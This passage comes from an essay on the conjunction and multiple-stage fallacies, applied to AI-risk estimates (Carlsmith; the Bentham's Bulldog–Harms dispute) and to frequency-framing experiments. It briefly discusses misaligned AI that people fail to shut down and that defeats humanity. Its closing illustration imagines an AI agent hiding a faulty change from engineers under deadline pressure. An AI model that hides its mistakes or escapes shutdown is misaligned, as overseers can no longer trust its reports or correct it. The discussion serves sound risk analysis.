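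Carlsmith's premises cover many scenarios because they do not specify a year before 2070, a company or a weapon. His 5% is therefore much closer than Marcus's figure to the probability of the target outcome. His estimate still leaves out some routes, such as people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, or many AI systems that are each safe but together leave people with no control.

Critics of the calculation worry more that the premises depend on one another. If making AI safe proves very hard, for example, people may also be worse than they expected at stopping an unsafe system. Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities, and those who thought one premise likely tended to think others likely too. There were too few reviewers for this to be strong evidence, but we would expect this pattern if each person's estimates came from a general view of how dangerous AI is.

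The result is also sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative" AI by 2043. They multiplied ten steps, with probabilities from 16% to 95%, covering software, the cost of computing, robots, and disruptions such as wars and pandemics. They too judged each step given the earlier ones, so they avoided the simplest version of the error. But with ten steps, a forecaster who gave no step more than 80% could not have reached a final estimate above 11%.

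Some of the steps may also help bring about others. If people invented cheap AI that could learn new skills quickly, it could help them design robots and build more computer chips. A forecaster would then have to raise the estimates for those later steps considerably, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that people find this difficult.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can reply that they set a high standard, because by "transformative" they meant AI able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than the cost of hiring a person. A much narrower or more expensive system could still be dangerous, so their 0.4% is not an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. It also doesn't contradict Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise, because he allowed 27 more years and did not require AI to be so cheap or so good at physical work.

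### Multiplying the chances of safety

Listing many ways for something to happen can produce the opposite error. Suppose the power supply to a city could fail this winter in 12 independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one failure is 11%. An engineer who thinks 1% sounds overconfident and says 5% for each will get 46%. He combined the figures correctly, but overestimating each one by only 4 percentage points made a failure seem about four times as likely as it is.

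This is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to safety. The city keeps its power only if it avoids all 12 failures, so the engineer has multiplied 12 chances of success that are each slightly too low. Ignoring a common cause can also make the total too high. In the example of the fast and slow worlds, treating the five steps as independent gives a 97% chance that at least one happens, but the correct figure is 70%.

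Both kinds of error come up in a recent dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or permanently disempower everyone. He gave a 90% chance that people would eventually build superintelligent AI and a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to make it safe. He then gave a 30% chance that better methods would also fail, a 40% chance that people would not shut the AI down after a warning, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity.

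Max Harms, who researches AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and said that he had estimated the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones had happened. He thought his argument differed from Silver's because a candidate who passes three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas if one way of making AI safe fails, the later ones are still far from certain to fail.

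Harms replied that someone can intend to take the earlier stages into account without fully doing so. Bentham's Bulldog had also appealed to general uncertainty about each step, and Harms gave an example of how that can go wrong. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI separately for each of the next hundred years, and chooses 99% every time because it sounds reasonable. The chance that AI kills everyone within the century would then be 63%. Harms is very pessimistic about AI, but he considers this a bad way to reach a pessimistic conclusion.

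The objection about dependence has some merit. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the problem may be very hard, in which case better methods would be more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that they fail from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. Also raising the chance that people fail to shut the AI down from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 7.8%. This doesn't show that either change is correct, and 7.8% is still far below the near-certainty claimed in the book.

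Harms also mentioned routes that the five stages leave out, including AI that obeys a person who wants to do harm. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that danger separately at 8%. Quoting only his 2.6% would therefore greatly understate how dangerous he thinks AI is. He considers even 2.6% alarmingly high.

### Checking such a calculation

The resident who gave the railway station a 34% chance can first ask whether the outcome needs every step. A property developer might pay for the station if the government refused. If there is a 20% chance of this after a refusal, and the builders are just as likely to finish on time, the total rises to 36%.

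He should then imagine reading in a newspaper that the government has approved and paid for the station, and ask why it did. If the most likely reason is that a minister wants to open the station before an election, the builders may have a better than 80% chance of finishing on time. He should use the higher figure only if he would believe it after reading the real news.

The resident can also test his estimate by changing the number of steps. He could divide the building work into the track and the platform. Each would need a chance of about 89% for the two together to have an 80% chance. If he gives each 80% instead, the total falls from 34% to 27%, although the project hasn't changed. He could also combine approval and payment into one question and see whether he still gives it 42%.

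His estimates for success and failure should add up to 100%, and he can compare them with how often similar towns have opened stations on time.

It also helps to change all the estimates slightly. Adding ten percentage points to each of the three original estimates gives 50%, and subtracting ten gives 21%. If he cannot defend his estimates to within ten points, he should not treat 34% as precise.

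## Frequency questions and other aids for readers

People make far fewer conjunction errors when they are asked "in how many of 100 cases" instead of "how probable", a change known as frequency framing. Tversky and Kahneman noticed this with a problem about heart attacks. Most students without statistical training gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Two small changes prevented most of these errors. One was to have the students estimate how many of the men were over 55 before they estimated the combination. The other was to tell them that the survey covered 100 men and ask how many fitted each description.

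| Share of students who made the error | Estimated the two original groups only | Also estimated men over 55 first |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Asked how many of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Each group had more than 100 students, so the fall from 65% is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 31% and 25% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which change helps more.

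Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. If the 100 men are in a hall and the 12 who have had a heart attack walk to one corner, no more than 12 men in that corner can be over 55. Someone who thinks in percentages may not picture these groups, and may answer from a general sense that age and heart attacks go together.

The bet and the "whether or not" wording had helped much less with Linda. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people apply the conjunction rule more readily to groups of people, such as men over 55, than to a person's properties, such as Linda being an active feminist. The rule applies equally to both, since every property defines the group of people who have it, but people don't seem to think of properties this way unprompted.

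### Whether the word or the counting helps

Later experimenters asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women like Linda each statement applied to, and found error rates of 22% and 17% in two experiments. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda, and none of 20 students made the error in one experiment and 13% of 23 students did in the next. When people rank the statements by probability, the typical rate is 87%. But Hertwig and Gigerenzer also cite a 1995 study in which 85% of people made the error even with frequencies.

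Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 percentage points of the improvement, less than half of the total, to estimating instead of ranking. They attribute the rest to the word "frequency", which, unlike "probable", has little meaning besides the mathematical one. When 20 students explained "frequency" in their own words, 54 of their 55 explanations were about numbers.

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer removed the features that make the groups easy to see. They described only Linda and asked students to imagine 200 women like her, and 20% made the error. When they didn't say how many women to imagine, 16% made the error. When they went back to 200 women but asked for the "probability" that Linda, picked at random from them, was a bank teller, 67% made it. This suggests that the word "probability" matters more than how easy the groups are to see.

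Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003), in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, argued that frequencies help only because they usually make the groups visible. One experiment in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* (Neace, Michaud and colleagues, 2008) used a disease that affects one in 1,000 Americans and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 50 of every 1,000 healthy people. Only one of roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of having the disease. People did better with frequencies than with probabilities alone. But they did about as well with probabilities when the problem asked them to imagine testing a sample of Americans, which made the ill person easier to see among all those with positive results. In the Linda problem, frequencies made no significant difference when seven other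 statements separated the combination from its parts.

Neace and colleagues then ran five experiments with the Linda problem. In the fourth, they varied both the type of question and whether it included the phrase "100 women who are like Linda".

| Share of students who made the error | With the 100 women | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the statements by probability | 74% | 71% |
| Estimated probabilities | 33% | 68% |
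| Estimated how many women | 31% | 60% |

Mentioning the 100 women roughly halved the errors in both kinds of estimate but did not reduce errors among students who had to rank the statements. The word "probability" did not visibly increase errors. In the fifth experiment, error rates were similar whether the problem mentioned 50, 100 or 279 women.

These results are hard to reconcile with Hertwig and Gigerenzer's, whose students rarely made the error even when the question didn't state the number of women. The answer sheet may explain part of the difference, because Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students filled in two blanks, "__ of __", and so had to write the size of the whole group each time. In their third experiment, Neace and colleagues compared a similar answer sheet with an ordinary "how many" question, and the error rate was 36% with the blanks and 56% without them. Writing the total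 beside each count may remind people that all the counts come from the same women.

Asking for frequencies seems to prevent the error without teaching the conjunction rule. In their second experiment, Neace and colleagues asked students to explain their answers. Only two of the 39 who had estimated frequencies described anything like reasoning about groups and subgroups, compared with 13 of the 69 who had worked with probabilities. A person who avoids the error on a well-designed form may therefore make it again without it.

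### A joint experiment by two opponents

Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether the error persists when people estimate frequencies and each person sees only one description. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1996 that it does. Hertwig replied that some people had taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to include everyone who was either. When he changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" in an experiment in Munich, the average estimate fell from 337 of 1,000 women to 125, slightly below the 132 for bank tellers.

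Hertwig and Kahneman designed new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, rather than continue to publish replies to each other. According to *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with both "who are" and "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", because neither phrase can easily mean "either". Kahneman agreed about "who are", which he thought gave a strong hint, but predicted that the error would remain with "and are".

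Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many of the women were high-school teachers. The two sides had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig's had no extra category like the teachers, while Kahneman's had five. Participants in Kahneman's experiment ranked these five and the main description before estimating any numbers.

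| Average estimate, out of 100 women | First experiment | Hertwig's experiment | Kahneman's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Combined with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

Hertwig's and Kahneman's predictions were both partly wrong. In the first experiment, the conjunction error appeared with all three phrases, including the one that both men had expected to remove it. In Hertwig's experiment, the error disappeared with "and are" and "who are", which Kahneman said completely surprised him. In Kahneman's own experiment, it appeared again with "and are".

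Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that an extra category makes people compare descriptions, and that comparing makes the error more likely, but explained this differently. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are". An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing the categories. Kahneman thought that people who see a single description study its wording, while those who compare several rely instead on how well each one fits Linda.

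The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues used Hertwig's design, without extra categories, and had more than twice as many people in each group. For Linda, the average answer with "and are" was 19.6, almost the same as with "and" and about twice the average for bank tellers. This supports Kahneman's original prediction, at least for Linda, and casts doubt on the one experiment in which clearer wording had removed the error.

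Asking "how many of 100" worked best when the same person estimated both the narrow group and the wider one. A scenario normally describes only the narrow group, so the reader has to write down the wider one before the question can help.

### When the cases are imaginary

The health survey covered men who could in principle be counted, but nobody can survey 100 versions of next year. Anyone who accepts Gigerenzer's objection to applying probability theory to single cases therefore has a reason not to assume that the survey's results will carry over to a single future.

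Counting the 100 women like Linda helped even though they are imaginary, but most people have met bank tellers and feminists and can draw on that experience when they imagine these women. Someone who imagines 100 futures in which AI does most office work has never seen such a future and can invent all of them to match an opinion they already hold. In that case, "30 of 100" may be only another way to write "30%".

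There is little direct evidence on how well these aids work for forecasts. In the football study by Erceg and Galic, men who seldom bet made somewhat fewer conjunction errors when asked how many times out of 100 a bet would win, but frequent bettors made slightly more. The questionnaire may have been a poor test of the frequency question, because the men judged all the single results first and could not look back at them. This made it hard to see which bets contained which, as with Sloman and colleagues' seven statements.

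Counting imagined futures can keep a set of estimates consistent, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. Someone who has written "20 of 100" beside an outcome will find it hard to write "30 of 100" beside one way of reaching it.

### Training, bets and past frequencies

Courses in statistics helped people with the Linda problem only when the overlap between the statements was easy to see. Shorter training may help more. Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and colleagues gave people a few classic reasoning puzzles with a brief explanation of each right answer. Many then solved new puzzles correctly, even when they had to answer quickly. But the new puzzles closely resembled the old ones, and a reader who has learned to recognize the Linda problem may not notice the same structure in a story about a trade war.

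The Good Judgment Project gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers a short course on probability. They then forecast political events somewhat more accurately than volunteers who had not taken it. This is better evidence than any puzzle, because the forecasts were scored against what happened. But the course taught several habits together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, and the volunteers answered short questions instead of judging stories.

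Bets and payments for correct answers have had a modest effect, both in the Linda problem and in the studies that Yechiam and Zeif combined. A reader can try a bet without money by imagining two tickets, one that pays if the outcome happens and one that pays only if it happens the way the scenario describes, and asking which is better to hold. The first ticket is at least as good because it pays whenever the second does.

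Consistent estimates can still all be too high. Forecasters can check for this by starting from how often similar events have happened, a habit taught in the Good Judgment Project's course. The difficulty is choosing which events are similar. Suppose someone wants to forecast whether a new law on AI will pass within a year. They might find that 5% of all bills in that parliament pass in that time, but 80% of those the government supports. The second figure is the better start if the government supports this bill. If it has only promised to "look at" the idea, neither group fits well, and a reasonable first estimate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. Forecasters who disagree can still see from these figures that they are disagreeing about how firmly the government is committed.

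None of these aids seems to have been tested on a narrative of several pages. The heart-attack and Linda problems take less than a minute to read, and they put the two descriptions close together. In a long scenario, the reader has to work out what the outcome is and which events are details, and may already be absorbed in the story by then. Considering other endings also helps, as long as they are believable, but the evidence for this also comes mostly from short exercises.

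### Language models as checkers

A reader could ask a language model to look for conjunction errors in a forecast. Testing the model on the Linda problem first could give a misleading result, because the problem and its answer appear in many textbooks and web pages.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested for the conjunction fallacy in Jev, a model that chooses between given answers and gives each a probability. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times with the original wording, but was wrong all 500 times with an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer.

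The researchers then wrote 30 more problems of the same kind and gave each one to Jev 500 times. Jev got 54% of the answers wrong. It was always right on 11 problems and always wrong on nine. It was right 52% of the time when the combination was the second option and 40% when it was the first. On two problems, it was always wrong with one order and always right with the other. Jev is built for fast decisions and does not write out any reasoning, so these figures are a poor guide to how a general chatbot would do.

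However, general models have shown a similar weakness. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight of them two sets of probability problems. On average, the models solved 96% of the standard exercises but only 59% of the problems with a tempting wrong answer. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems, and by up to 34% when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion.

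Models can also do badly when a familiar puzzle is made easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. The models did well on the originals but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated steps from the original solution. They did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, so they were able to solve the problem when it did not resemble the famous one. Newer models may be less easily misled than those tested.

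Newer models have already done better on some questions of this kind. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put ten classic questions about beliefs to several models. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of them rationally, while the later and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor also helped slightly. The questions came from published experiments, so the later model may have done well partly because its training data included them.

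These findings suggest leaving statements such as "I think this scenario has about a 40% chance" out of the prompt, since they could influence the answer. They also suggest asking again with the options reversed, and once more with the names and setting changed. Repeating the question word for word can also be informative, since *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that older models such as ChatGPT-4 frequently gave different answers to identical prompts. Models may be more useful for a task that needs no probabilities, such as listing every event that a scenario assumes. The reader can check that list against the text and then, without any help, check whether the whole scenario has been rated more likely than any one of its events.

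### Reading a scenario step by step

This scenario is invented and its numbers are illustrative. In 2028 the company that handles most of a country's card payments lets AI agents maintain its software. The following year one of the agents makes a faulty change and, under pressure to meet a deadline, hides it from the engineers. In March 2030 the fault spreads, and for three days nobody in the country can pay by card.

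A shopkeeper who has read this story first writes down only the outcome he cares about: "Card payments fail across the country for at least a day between 2027 and 2030." He leaves out AI, the deadline and the month, and he writes "at least a day" because one day without cards would be bad enough for him.

Next he estimates the chance of that outcome, starting from past cases. If 40 similar countries have had two such failures between them in ten years, that is two failures in 400 country-years, or 0.5% a year for each country and about 2% over four years. About 20 of 1,000 imagined futures would then include a failure. He uses 1,000 futures instead of 100 to count rare events in whole numbers. Because AI agents are a new source of faults, he raises the figure from 20 to 30.

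He then counts the futures that follow the story, taking each group from the one before.

| Of 1,000 futures | Number |
|---|---|
| The company lets AI agents maintain its software | 400 |
| Among those, a serious fault gets past the company's checks | 60 |
| Among those, card payments fail nationwide for at least a day | 15 |
| Among those, an agent had hidden the fault | 3 |

Only the last row comes close to the scenario as written, though it leaves out the month and the exact length of the failure. In the other 12 futures in the third row, payments fail for much the same reason but nobody hides anything, and the shopkeeper is no better off.

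Now he adds the other routes, counting each future once, under the cause of its first failure. He thinks an AI agent at some other company would cause the first failure in five futures, and cyberattacks, power cuts and ordinary human mistakes would cause it in 35 more. With the 15 from the table, the total is 55.

His first estimate was 30, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. Most of the gap comes from the ordinary causes. He gave them 35 futures when he listed them one by one, although past failures suggest about 20. Unless he knows of a reason cyberattacks or power cuts have become more common, he should go back to 20, which lowers the total to 40.

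The remaining difference is in the extra futures he allowed for AI, which were ten at first and 20 when he counted. Perhaps he had forgotten that other companies use AI agents too, in which case the higher figure is better. Or perhaps 60 serious faults in 400 futures is too many for a company that tests every change before using it. If he halves the 60 and leaves the later proportions alone, the story's route leads to a failure in seven or eight futures instead of 15, and the total falls to about 32. He could ask someone who works with payment software how often faults get past the checks, since more counting can't settle the question.

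If he had finished the story feeling that it had a 10% chance of coming true, he would have been expecting a hidden fault and a failure in 100 of the 1,000 futures. He now expects no more than about 40 with a failure of any kind. To decide whether to keep more cash in the till, he needs the figure of 30 to 40. He puts the number that AI adds at between 10 and 20, which would matter more to a regulator considering limits on AI agents. Neither decision depends on the three futures in which an agent hides the fault.
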